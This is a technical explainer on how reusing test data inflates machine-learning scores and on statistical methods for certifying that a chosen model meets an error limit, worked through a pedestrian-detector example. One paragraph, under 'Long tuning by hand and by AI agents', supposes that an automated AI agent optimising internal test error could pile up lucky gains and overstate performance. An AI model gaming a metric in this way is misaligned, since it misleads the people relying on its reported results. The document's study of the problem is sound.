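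Small differences in difficulty mattered a great deal. For ImageNet, paid workers picked the photographs that showed a given object. When Recht and colleagues kept only the photographs that the most workers had picked, the models scored about two points higher than on the original test set. With a selection that matched the original more closely, the models scored about twelve points lower.

Over-fitting probably explains little of the drop in accuracy, but the experiment can't rule it out. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the test set might have contributed roughly the same amount to every model's drop, which would leave the models' order unchanged. A harder test set can also by itself produce a slope above 1 among accurate models, which could hide a mild effect of reuse.

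### Public and hidden scores in competitions

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) largely avoided the problem of test sets differing in difficulty by using data from Kaggle, a website that hosts competitions. Each competition has a public leaderboard and a private one that decides the final ranking. Kaggle normally splits the test set between the two at random, so entrants who over-fit to the public part should score lower on the private part.

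The study covered 120 competitions, 34 of them scored by accuracy. In all but one of those 34, the private scores closely followed the public ones. The study then examined the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions, where over-fitting was most likely. The two scores differed by at most about one point, and in one competition the private scores were higher. One competition received about 35,000 submissions.

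A finer statistical test found more large gaps than a random split should produce, especially among the top submissions. Five competitions also had clearly larger average gaps. One had not split its test data at random, and the others had very few test cases or very few independent ones. In a competition on brain recordings, for example, about 4,000 test cases came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a test set of at least 10,000 cases, but say a reliable recommendation needs broader research.

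Kaggle entrants have good reason to avoid over-fitting, because private scores decide who wins. A team whose model must pass a test it can see has an incentive to over-fit to that test. Even on Kaggle, some entrants tune their models to the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition to detect the Higgs boson in which the leader of the public ranking finished eighth. That team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

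*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) presents further competitions in which the two scores diverged, but it selected some of them for having the largest gaps, so they don't show how common the problem is. Very small test sets also remain a concern. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition for AI systems, acknowledged a risk of over-fitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks.

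The two large studies are seven years old, and the models in them are older. The studies remain the best evidence on how several years of use by many people affects a test set.

### Why the effect is often small

One reason is that models often make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted two models as agreeing on an image if both got it right or both got it wrong. The models agreed on 85% of the images, whereas models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have agreed on 62%. In an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, randomly chosen candidates agreed on 97.5% of the images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been independent.

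For models fixed in advance, the ordinary union bound lets researchers measure about 257,000 models to within one percentage point on the 50,000 ImageNet test images. The ImageNet comparison also found that accounting for this overlap, which limits the role of luck, roughly quadruples that number.

ImageNet's thousand possible answers also make over-fitting harder. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* describes attempts to inflate an ImageNet score as much as possible. The most effective attack used an existing model to narrow each image down to its two most likely labels. After receiving 5,000 scores, it had raised the measured accuracy by only about three points. A well-meaning team is unlikely to inflate its score this way by accident.

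### Tuning on the test data deliberately

The most direct measurement comes from Delft University of Technology, where Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They wanted to find out how much a team gains by tuning on the test set, which the usual rule forbids. The practice is not rare. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the official example code for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, keeps the saved copy of a network that scores best on the same ImageNet images that researchers use to report results.

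Each run of the experiment had four steps:

1. Draw a training set at random from all the labelled cases, and divide the cases left over into equal validation and test halves.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of hyper-parameters, including the random seed, and train a model with each.
3. Score all 30 models on both halves.
4. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compare their test scores.

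The researchers did this 30 times for each of eight networks on each of five benchmarks. Two were CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a small artificial task based on handwritten digits. The other three were language tasks: judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

In the table, the gap is the extra test accuracy gained by choosing on the test half. The last two columns are for the network that was most accurate when tuned on validation data.

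| Benchmark | Test cases per run | Gap for the eight networks, in points | Runs with no gap | Measured error, tuned on validation → on test data | Relative fall in measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% | 4.64% → 4.53% | 2.4% |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% | 35.41% → 34.44% | 2.7% |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20% | 13.78% → 13.22% | 4.1% |
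| RTE | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 26% | 26.38% → 25.12% | 4.8% |
| MRPC | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% | 13.77% → 12.78% | 7.2% |

None of this gain is real, because the researchers divided the leftover cases at random, and a model chosen on one half is on average exactly as good as a model chosen on the other. The two groups of models also had nearly the same accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images that Recht and colleagues had collected. Models chosen on validation data averaged 86.16%, and those chosen on test data averaged 86.12%.

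The gaps are still much smaller than they would be if the candidates were equally good and made independent mistakes. With 30 such candidates, the best score would be too high by about 0.4 points for the top CIFAR-10 network and 2.6 points for the top MRPC network. The measured gaps were 0.11 and 0.99. Many runs had no gap, nearly always because the same settings won on both halves. When Fregonara and colleagues reran one MNIST-1D network with 100 settings per search and 10,000 test cases, the same settings won on both halves in 16 of 30 runs, compared with 17 of 30 before.

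They also report that the effect was statistically significant for every network on every benchmark. The size of the gap is more informative, because a model chosen for having the best test score can't have a lower test score than another model from the same search. Their significance test therefore only checks whether the two choices differ often enough.

The rankings barely changed. On CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE, the eight networks ranked in the same order whichever half the researchers used for tuning. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent networks swapped places, and in both cases the two were too close to tell apart. The best network stayed the same on all five benchmarks. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on test data does fairly little harm to a benchmark if everyone does it, and they want researchers to report it openly.

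The paper also acknowledges several limits. Random search ignores earlier scores, so tuning by hand or Bayesian optimisation could produce larger gaps. Thirty settings is a small budget, and the rerun with 100 covered only one network. Each gap comes from a single search, whereas the inflation of a real benchmark builds up as many groups reuse the same test set. The study covers only image-type and language tasks.

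### When tuning picks a worse model

A search can also do harm by replacing a good model with a worse one that happens to have a better validation score. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this overtuning in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They measure it by checking whether the search had already ranked a better model first and then dropped it.

A reanalysis of seven published collections of search results excluded searches that could barely have improved the starting model. Of the remaining searches, about 60% showed no over-tuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible improvement. In about 10%, over-tuning was severe enough that the search ended with a worse model than it started with. One collection had almost no over-tuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches.

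Schneider and colleagues looked more closely at one collection of data sets with between 500 and 5,000 cases each. Having 5,000 cases instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of over-tuning. Repeated cross-validation also helped, compared with a single split. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off. Some flexible models were far more vulnerable than a simple linear one.

The evidence on searches that learn from earlier scores, such as Bayesian optimisation, is mixed. In the same collection, over-tuning was slightly more likely with Bayesian optimisation than with random search, but about a quarter smaller when it happened. Schneider and colleagues also cite experiments in which Bayesian optimisation produced a larger gap between validation and test scores than random search but found slightly better models. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes over-tuning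 as an open problem.

The effect is probably largest in small medical data sets, as Varma and Simon's experiment with 40 samples suggests. A hospital may have thousands of images from only a few dozen patients, and the brain-recording competition shows that the number of people can matter more than the number of recordings.

Leakage can distort results much more than tuning does. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting hundreds of papers. It also re-examines research on predicting civil wars, in which complex models had seemed to beat older statistical methods. Correcting the errors removed that advantage. These are failures to separate the data properly, so they are weak evidence of how much damage careful reuse does. But a carmaker worried about using its test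 data for the fortieth time should first check that the same street isn't in both the training and test sets.

### Is the danger overstated?

There is a strong case that engineers worry too much about reusing test data. Thousands of people tuned models to ImageNet and Kaggle test sets for years, with strong incentives to score well, and the effect was usually too small to change any conclusion. In the Delft study, tuning on test data lowered the measured error on CIFAR-10 by an average of 0.12 percentage points. Testing the same networks on new photographs, collected in almost the same way, raised their average error from 6.1% to 13.8%. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that changes in the data are a more pressing problem than reuse, and question whether limiting reuse makes models more reliable.

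Strict rules also have drawbacks. A company that pays for a fresh test set after every round has less money for footage from new cities and bad weather, and engineers can't fix failures they aren't allowed to look at. A modest safety margin would have covered every gap in the Delft table. For example, a team that needs an error rate of 5% could aim for 4.5%.

This argument is convincing for choosing between candidates. If reusing the validation data inflates every candidate's score by about the same amount, the best one still scores highest. The carmaker's team can keep comparing models on the same data for a long time without much risk of picking a bad one, provided the data set is large and the team watches for over-tuning.

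A safety requirement sets a fixed limit on a model's error rate, so a shift in measured error matters even if it is equal for every candidate. Suppose the limit is 4.6%. The best CIFAR-10 network in the Delft study had a measured error of 4.64% when the researchers tuned it on validation data and 4.53% when they tuned it on test data. Tuning on test data would have turned a narrow fail into a pass without making the network any better. A stable ranking doesn't show whether a model still meets the limit. In the study by Recht and colleagues, the top CIFAR-10 model stayed in first place on the new images, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%.

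Fregonara and colleagues stress that the gap from tuning on test data is usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs. That is a sensible yardstick for comparing networks. But random variation makes some scores too high and others too low, and an ordinary confidence interval allows for it. The interval does not allow for the gap, which always makes the model look better. By a rough calculation, if the team had tuned on the test data, a claim made with 95% confidence would really have about 86% confidence for the best CIFAR-10 network and about 80% for the best MRPC network.

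### Rare failures and small groups

The Delft benchmarks have error rates between about 5% and 40%, far above most safety limits. The results do suggest a way to extrapolate. On all five benchmarks, the gap for the best network was between 0.55 and 0.8 standard errors. When errors are rare, the standard error as a share of the error rate depends almost entirely on how many errors the testers expect to see:

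relative standard error ≈ 1 / √(expected number of errors)

If a search over 30 random settings always produced a gap of 0.55 to 0.8 standard errors, the measured error rate would be too low by these amounts:

| Expected errors in the test data | Relative standard error | Measured error rate too low by |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 2 to 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 6 to 8% |
| 25 | 20% | 11 to 16% |
| 10 | 32% | 17 to 25% |

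Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for rare errors, so the lower rows are only a guide. Still, they show why 10,000 cases may be plenty for a benchmark but too few for checking a safety limit. A model exactly at a limit of 1 error in 1,000 would make about ten errors in 10,000 cases, and a single short search could make its measured error rate a fifth lower than its true rate.

The same applies to small groups within a large test set. The carmaker might have 20,000 internal test frames but only a few hundred that show someone in a wheelchair, with perhaps ten misses among them. If the team tunes the model to lower that miss rate, it is relying on those ten errors, however large the rest of the data set is. Similarity between candidates doesn't remove the danger either, because a long search can leave the same fault in every candidate. All 66 ImageNet models got the same 4.7% of the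 images wrong.

### Long tuning by hand and by AI agents

Tuning a pedestrian detector for six months differs from running one random search, because the team reads lists of failures, keeps changes that helped, and combines them. The ImageNet and Kaggle results are reassuring about this sort of work, since people there also learned from earlier scores. But those results come mostly from large test sets and fairly common errors, and ImageNet has a thousand classes. They don't show how far six months of tuning would distort the carmaker's count of ten misses.

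The effect of automated search by AI agents is harder still to judge, and none of the studies described here tested it. An agent that proposes changes, trains models and reads the scores could go through thousands of rounds. If its only instruction is to lower the error on the internal test data, it might combine many small lucky gains, as the majority-vote attack did, without anyone intending to cheat. But it could also stick to standard methods and produce candidates as similar to one another as those in earlier searches, and the effect might then stay small.

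The carmaker can measure part of the effect on its own data. Before a search starts, it can divide its validation drives at random into two halves and let the developers or the agent see scores from only one. When the search ends, the team scores the selected model on the other half. The difference between the two scores, averaged over several searches with new splits, estimates how much better tuning makes the model look than it is. Halving the data makes this estimate noisy and probably somewhat too high for the full set. If the requirement concerns rare misses, the hidden half may contain too few of them to measure the difference.

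## How can one model be chosen from many with a guarantee on its error rate?

Holding back half of the validation drives shows roughly how much tuning inflates a score, but the carmaker needs to know whether a particular model meets its limit. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a general way to answer this with a stated confidence, by separating the search for good candidates from the final test. The developers search however they like on one set of data, then test a fixed list of candidates on fresh data, with a correction for the number of candidates.

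### The procedure

A candidate can be a trained network, or one network combined with a particular setting such as a decision threshold. Its true risk is the average loss expected in use. If a missed pedestrian counts as 1 and a detected one as 0, the true risk is the true miss rate. The steps are:

1. Fix the list of K candidates, the limit α on the true risk, and the family-wise error δ that the company will accept.
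2. Collect n calibration cases, which are labelled cases that played no part in training or in drawing up the list. Internal test data will do if nobody has used them yet.
3. For each candidate, take as the null hypothesis that its true risk exceeds α. A null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to refute, so every candidate counts as unacceptable until the data show otherwise.
4. Compute a p-value for each candidate, which measures how easily an unacceptable candidate could have done this well by luck.
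5. Correct for the number of candidates, and keep those whose p-values are still small enough.
6. Release any one of the survivors. If there are none, release nothing.

For misses, the p-value comes straight from the binomial distribution. If a candidate misses m of the n pedestrians, then

p-value = P(at most m misses in n cases, if the true miss rate is α)

Setting E from the earlier tuning example missed 8 of 200 pedestrians, or 4%, where the limit was 5%. A model with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would miss 8 or fewer 33% of the time, so E's p-value is 0.33. This is weak evidence that E meets the limit, even before correcting for the search that found it.

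The procedure guarantees that

P(every survivor has a true risk of at most α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the random draw of calibration cases. The word "every" is what gives the developers their freedom. In at least 95% of draws (for δ = 5%) there is no bad candidate among the survivors, so no method of choosing one could pick a bad one. The developers may take the survivor with the fewest false alarms, and they may even count those false alarms on the same calibration data.

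### Ten thresholds for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the carmaker wants to choose a decision threshold for one trained network. It lists ten thresholds, limits missed encounters to 1% and accepts a family-wise error of 5%. Its calibration data contain 5,000 independent encounters with pedestrians. The counts below are invented, but the p-values are exact.

| Threshold | Misses in 5,000 | Measured miss rate | p-value | Bonferroni (p ≤ 0.005) | Fixed order (p ≤ 0.05) | False alarms per 10,000 km |
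|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.28% | below 0.0001 | Pass | Pass | 9.0 |
| 0.10 | 19 | 0.38% | below 0.0001 | Pass | Pass | 5.2 |
| 0.15 | 24 | 0.48% | below 0.0001 | Pass | Pass | 3.5 |
| 0.20 | 28 | 0.56% | 0.0005 | Pass | Pass | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 31 | 0.62% | 0.0026 | Pass | Pass | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | 37 | 0.74% | 0.033 | Fail | Pass | 1.5 |
| 0.35 | 43 | 0.86% | 0.18 | Fail | Fail, testing stops | 1.2 |
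| 0.40 | 49 | 0.98% | 0.48 | Fail | Not tested | 1.0 |
| 0.45 | 58 | 1.16% | 0.88 | Fail | Not tested | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | 70 | 1.40% | above 0.99 | Fail | Not tested | 0.7 |

The threshold 0.40 has the fewest false alarms of any with a measured miss rate under 1%, so a team relying only on measured rates would choose it. However, its 49 misses are weak evidence that its true miss rate is under 1%, because a threshold with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce 49 misses or fewer almost half the time.

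The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the ten candidate thresholds, so each needs a p-value of at most 0.005, or no more than 32 misses. Five thresholds pass, and the team would release the model with a threshold of 0.25.

Testing candidates in a fixed order avoids dividing the 5% among them. The team chooses the order before seeing the calibration data, tests each candidate at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It can release a bad candidate only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Candidates after that one add no risk, because the team tests them only if that mistake has already happened.

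Thresholds have an obvious order, since the detector also misses at 0.30 any pedestrian it misses at 0.25, so the lowest threshold is the safest. The team tests upward from there, accepting up to 38 misses at each threshold, and releases the detector with a threshold of 0.30, which gives a quarter fewer false alarms than 0.25. If the true miss rate at some threshold is 0.7%, that threshold has about a 73% chance of passing in this order and only a 34% chance with Bonferroni.

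The advantage grows with the length of the list:

| Candidates on the list | Most misses allowed with Bonferroni | Most misses allowed in fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 |
| 10 | 32 | 38 |
| 100 | 28 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 38 |

A bad order loses this advantage. If the team had started at 0.50, it would have stopped at once without passing any candidate. When nobody knows where the good candidates lie, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points in the order and dividing the 5% among those points only. They also describe a more general scheme, sequential graphical testing, in which each candidate's share of the 5% goes to its neighbours if it passes.

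The type of p-value matters as much as the correction. A common choice for losses between 0 and 1 comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

p-value = e^(−2n(α − measured risk)²), if the measured risk is below α

This is valid but much too cautious for rare errors. Even a detector with no misses in 5,000 encounters would get a p-value of 0.37 and fail. It would need about 26,500 encounters without a miss to pass the Bonferroni test, compared with 528 with the exact binomial calculation.

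### A test on photographs of clothing

In the monograph *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (June 2026), Farzaneh and Simeone collect the extensions of Learn then Test and try them out. In one experiment, they trained 12 versions of a simple classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small grey pictures of clothes in ten categories. The versions differed in how many features they kept from each picture (5, 20 or 80) and in the strength of regularisation. The limit on the error rate and the accepted family-wise error were both 20%.

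In one run with 10,000 calibration pictures, the four versions with 5 features had error rates of almost 30%, and the four with 20 features were just above the limit, at 20.1% or 20.2%, so all eight failed. The four versions with 80 features had error rates of about 16% and passed easily, even with Hoeffding p-values and the Bonferroni correction. Over 100 random splits of the data, the usual method, taking the version with the lowest measured error, exceeded the limit in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for Learn then Test.

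That gap is hard to interpret. In this experiment both methods choose the version with the lowest measured error, so they make the same choice whenever Learn then Test passes at least one version. The gap can only come from runs in which nothing passed, or from some other difference in the set-up. In the run with 10,000 pictures, both methods would have released the same model. So when developers choose by the same error rate that the limit applies to, Learn then Test mainly stops them from releasing a model on too little evidence. It changes which model they choose when they also want something else, such as fewer false alarms.

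### Several requirements at once

The carmaker also has a limit on false alarms. The null hypothesis for each candidate is then that it breaks at least one of the limits, and its p-value is the largest of the p-values for the separate limits. Taking the largest needs no extra correction. If a candidate breaks the miss limit, for example, its p-value for misses will rarely be small, and the largest p-value is at least as large as that one.

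But the thresholds no longer have an obvious order. The lowest ones produce the fewest misses but the most false alarms, so a team that started there might stop immediately. In Pareto testing, which Farzaneh and Simeone describe, the team splits its calibration cases in two. It uses one part to find the candidates on the Pareto front and rank them by how likely they are to meet all the limits. It then tests them in that order on the other part.

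The split leaves only 2,500 encounters for testing, so a candidate may miss at most 16, or 0.64%. This is the same share allowed under Bonferroni for ten thresholds tested on all 5,000. The split therefore doesn't improve the miss limit for ten candidates, but it helps with hundreds, provided the good ones come early.

Farzaneh and Simeone show that tuning can produce settings that break a requirement nobody tested. They tuned a program that shares out radio capacity among phones, with limits on the average delay of 10 milliseconds for one class of user and 12 for another. When they tested only the first limit, the chosen settings broke the second in 83% of 100 runs, and when they tested only the second, the settings broke the first in 87%. Pareto testing kept both delays under control.

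An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues is closer to SMIRK's anomaly detector. They chose two thresholds together for a classifier of small photographs. One set when the system rejected an image as unfamiliar, and the other set how many possible labels it gave an accepted image. The limits were to reject at most 5% of familiar images and to omit the correct label for at most 1% of accepted images. With 8,000 calibration images, the thresholds chosen by their graphical method broke these limits in 10% of 1,000 random splits, which equals the family-wise error rate they had permitted. The system also rejected over 99% of images from a different collection.

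### Stopping early

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the testers fix the number of cases in advance, so extending a zero-failure test after an error raised the chance of passing a bad model. With an e-value, the testers can look at the results as often as they like. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the candidate exceeds the limit, so a large e-value is evidence that the candidate is acceptable.

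One way to build an e-value is to bet against the null hypothesis. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each case:

new stake = old stake × (1 + μ × (α − loss))

The number μ sets the size of the bet. With α = 0.01 and μ = 0.5, each detected pedestrian multiplies the stake by 1.005 and each miss multiplies it by 0.505. If the true miss rate is above 1%, the tester loses on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So a tester checking one candidate can stop and pass it as soon as the stake reaches 20. With ten candidates and a Bonferroni correction, a candidate's stake must reach 200.

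With a threshold whose true miss rate is 0.3%, the stake would reach 200 after roughly 1,800 encounters on average, so the carmaker would avoid most of the 5,000 encounters. If the true miss rate is close to the limit, the stake grows slowly and the test may need far more than 5,000 encounters. Even a detector with no misses needs 1,063 encounters to reach 200 with this bet, about twice as many as in a test of fixed size.

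Adaptive Learn then Test uses e-values to decide both what to test next and when to stop. In each round, the testers pick the most promising candidates, run them on new cases, update the stakes and check whether enough candidates have passed. This saves little computing when the candidates are ten thresholds for one network, because a single run gives the result for all ten. It helps more when each candidate needs its own trial. Farzaneh and Simeone mention robot controllers, where every trial wears out hardware and may be dangerous.

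### Limiting the worst cases

The average loss can be low even when a few results are very bad. If the loss is the time the detector takes to recognise a pedestrian, the average can be 0.2 seconds while one person in fifty takes two seconds to detect. Quantile risk control limits a quantile of the loss instead. For example, it can require the detector to recognise at least 99% of pedestrians within 0.3 seconds. In the radio example, the settings that met the limit on average delay still delayed more than a tenth of packets by over 10 milliseconds, while a version of Learn then Test for quantiles brought the 90th percentile below 10 milliseconds.

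For a single time limit, the carmaker can do this with the binomial test it already has. It counts any recognition slower than 0.3 seconds as a miss and tests whether the share of misses is at most 1%. Neither version limits how slow the remaining 1% can be.

### Why the false discovery rate is too weak here

Some versions of these methods control the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error. This is the average share of bad candidates among the survivors:

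false discovery rate = average of (bad survivors / all survivors), counted as 0 if nothing survives

Controlling the false discovery rate usually lets more candidates pass, which is useful to a researcher who will follow up many leads and can tolerate a few false ones. But a carmaker releases only one model. Suppose a procedure always passes 20 thresholds, 19 acceptable and one unacceptable, so its false discovery rate is 5%. If the unacceptable threshold is the highest of the 20, it produces the fewest false alarms, and a team that picks the passing threshold with the fewest false alarms will release it every time.

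An assessor should check which error a procedure controls. For example, the monograph includes a refinement of Pareto testing that uses prior knowledge about which settings are likely to be reliable, but its guarantee covers only the false discovery rate.

### Seldonian algorithms

Learn then Test starts once the candidates exist. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, put the safety test inside the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a permitted probability δ. For the pedestrian detector, g could be the true miss rate minus 1%. The algorithm a, given data D, must satisfy

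P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm first divides the data into two parts. It uses one part to search for a single solution that performs well and that it predicts will pass the safety test, then tests that solution on the other part. If the test gives enough confidence that the solution meets the safety constraint (g is at most zero), the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". Because the algorithm tests only one candidate, it doesn't need to correct for testing several.

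Thomas and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In one, algorithms predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%.

In another task, the algorithms predicted whether a student's average grade would be above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Over 250 trials, only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five. Two existing methods designed for fairness each violated at least one definition. The Seldonian algorithms lost little accuracy and found solutions once they had a reasonable amount of data.

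The medical example was a program that calculates how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal, tested on simulated patients. A standard algorithm penalized low blood sugar in its objective, but it often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it improved on the original treatment with one to five months of data. This is good evidence that a penalty during training cannot replace a test on separate data.

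Thomas and colleagues stress that their experiments are proofs of principle, and none involved a large image network. Some of their algorithms rely on approximations that are inaccurate when errors are rare. Student's t-test, for example, estimates uncertainty from the spread of the results. If the safety data contain no misses, the spread is zero, and the test would pass the model even with only 20 cases. The carmaker would need an exact binomial test instead.

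Developers can also easily misuse a "no solution found" result by changing a setting and running the algorithm again on the same data, which amounts to reusing a test set.

### Objections and replies

The most practical complaint is that the list must be complete before anyone sees the calibration data, whereas developers get their best ideas from results. This is easy to solve for thresholds, because the team can list a thousand of them, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do in several experiments, and test them in order without a larger correction. The developers can also use any search they like on other data to draw up the list. But if they train a new network in response to the calibration results, they need fresh cases or a much larger correction. They must also choose the correction method in advance, because a team that sees 0.30 fail with Bonferroni and then switches to a fixed order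 has given itself two chances to pass.

The calibration cases must also be independent and resemble the cases in use, as for any test on untouched data. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases, and Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that all the errors could fall in one group. The carmaker can guard against this for wheelchair users by setting a separate requirement for how often the system misses them and taking the largest p-value, as with false alarms. It would then need at least 299 encounters with wheelchair users, all without a miss, to pass even one threshold at the same limit.

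These methods suit thresholds better than settings that require retraining. Farzaneh and Simeone restrict their monograph to settings that developers can change after training, because even one training run of a very large model is expensive. The mathematics also works for separately trained models, and their clothing experiment compared 12 such classifiers. For a pedestrian detector of moderate size, the team could train a dozen networks, freeze them and test them all. But networks have no natural order of safety, so the team would have to use Bonferroni or use some of its cases to find an order. Tuning only the threshold takes little compute, but it can't fix a poor network because it only trades misses for false alarms.

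If the limit is strict, every candidate may fail the test. If the carmaker lowered its limit from 1% to 1 in 1,000 and kept its 5,000 encounters, a detector with no misses would have a p-value of 0.0067 and fail the Bonferroni test for ten candidates. It would pass if the candidates were tested in a fixed order, but a detector with two misses would still fail. Published experiments mostly use far looser limits. In one by Angelopoulos and colleagues, an object detector had to find only half of the objects.

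When the evidence is too weak to show that any model meets the limit, an empty list of survivors is the correct result, and a method that always selects a model would hide this. But the guarantee counts every run without a survivor as a success, so the 5% limits the share of all runs that release a bad model, and the share of released models that are bad can be much higher. If 100 companies each submitted one detector slightly worse than the limit, about five would pass, and all five released detectors would be unacceptable.

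## What can be done when a model fails its final test?

Suppose the carmaker's testers run a candidate model on 2,995 hidden encounters, and it recognises the pedestrian too late in two of them. The engineers can't repair the model without knowing what went wrong, but anything they learn from these encounters makes the same data weaker evidence about the next model.

The testers should first check the labels, because a wrong label can make a good model fail. They should check the two failures and a random sample of the other encounters. If they check only the failures, every correction will favour the model.

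The failure may also be bad luck, since even a model with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit fails the zero-failure test about a quarter of the time. The company can test the same model again on new cases, but this must count as a second attempt because it gives the model another chance to pass.

### New data and a budget for attempts

The strongest remedy is to collect a new verification set and use the old one as validation data. The engineers can then watch every clip in the old set, find the cause of the failure and use the clips to compare repaired models. The company has to collect and label another few thousand encounters after each failure.

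The new test set must also be as hard as the old one. The rules for choosing cases can change a score a great deal, as they did on ImageNet, so a company could turn a fail into a pass by collecting easier cases. To prevent this, the testers should write down their rules before the first test and keep to them. They also need extra cases of the kind that caused the failure, because a new random sample may contain very few.

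Fresh data remove the influence of earlier results, but they don't remove the effect of trying repeatedly. Of five models exactly at the limit, each tested on its own data, at least one would still pass 23% of the time. To keep the total at 5%, the testers can split this error allowance over the attempts before the first test. With five attempts, each gets 1%, and the zero-failure test for a limit of 1 in 1,000 needs

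n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603 cases

| Attempts planned | Allowance for each | Cases in each test | Chance that a model ten times better than the limit fails one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3,688 | 31% |
| 5 | 1% | 4,603 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5,296 | 41% |

The shares don't have to be equal. A company that expects to pass the first test could assign 3% to it and 0.5% to each of the other four. The first test would then need only about 3,500 cases, and any later test would need about 5,300.

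### Sealed pools and limited reports

Five fresh tests of 4,603 cases would take about 23,000 encounters. The testers could instead collect a pool of 30,000 at the start, keep it sealed, and draw 4,603 at random for each test. If they set aside the cases they have used, the pool lasts for six tests, each as good as a test on newly collected data. If they put the cases back, about 15% of the second draw will have appeared in the first, and about half of the fifth draw will have appeared in an earlier test. In the worst case, the engineers have seen all the used cases and the model now handles every one correctly, so the error rate measured in the fifth test would be about half the true one. A pool also goes out of date. Testers can't use one collected before electric scooters became common to check how the model handles them, even if many cases remain unused.

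Another option, which needs less data, is to keep one verification set and tell the developers only whether the model passed. If testing stops at the first pass, the developers learn so little from a "fail" that 4,603 cases are enough for all five attempts. They then have to find the fault themselves, for example by staging encounters at night or in rain, and they may never find it. One unusually hard or mislabelled encounter can also block every candidate. A model ten times better than the limit would fail five tests in a row less than 1% of the time if each test used fresh data, but repeated failure can be more likely on a reused set because similar models may all miss the same pedestrian.

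Testers can make repair easier by describing the class of failure without showing samples, such as "pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles". This points the engineers towards a general weakness, but it also makes later models depend more on the test data. Suppose the testers must choose each description from a prewritten list of 20. Over five attempts, the team could build any of 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000 = 168,421 models, and the zero-failure test needs about 15,000 cases. A model with a tenth of the permitted failure rate would fail this test 78% of the time. Allowing three errors cuts this to about 20%, but the test then needs about 22,700 cases, nearly as many as five fresh tests combined. A free-form description can reveal far more than a choice from a list.

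### Thresholdout

Other rules let developers see scores but limit how much they can learn from them. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for a developer who has one dataset to use freely and a hidden one for checking results. The original version compares training scores with hidden scores, but the proof also holds for estimates from other sources. The carmaker would use validation scores, because a large network's training error is often far below its error on new data.

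The testers choose a threshold, say one percentage point, and a budget of corrections. For each candidate, the program does the following:

1. Compute the error rate on the validation data and on the hidden data.
2. Compare the gap between them with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, return the validation error and nothing else.
4. If the gap is larger, return the hidden error with noise added, take one from the budget, and draw part of the threshold's noise again.
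5. When the budget is empty, stop answering.

The first table in this reference includes a well-fitted candidate with a validation error of 5.0% and a test error of 5.3%. The program would normally return 5.0% for this candidate, so the developers would learn only that the validation score is roughly right. The table also includes a candidate that had over-fitted to the validation data, with a validation error of 4.4% and a test error of 7.1%. For that candidate, the program would return something close to 7.1% and reduce the budget by one.

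Without the noise, developers could submit many slightly different models and work out the exact hidden score from the point at which the answer changed. They could then learn which individual cases a change had fixed. Noise hides the effect of any one case, as differential privacy requires. The number of hidden cases needed therefore depends mainly on the number of corrections and grows only logarithmically with the number of questions.

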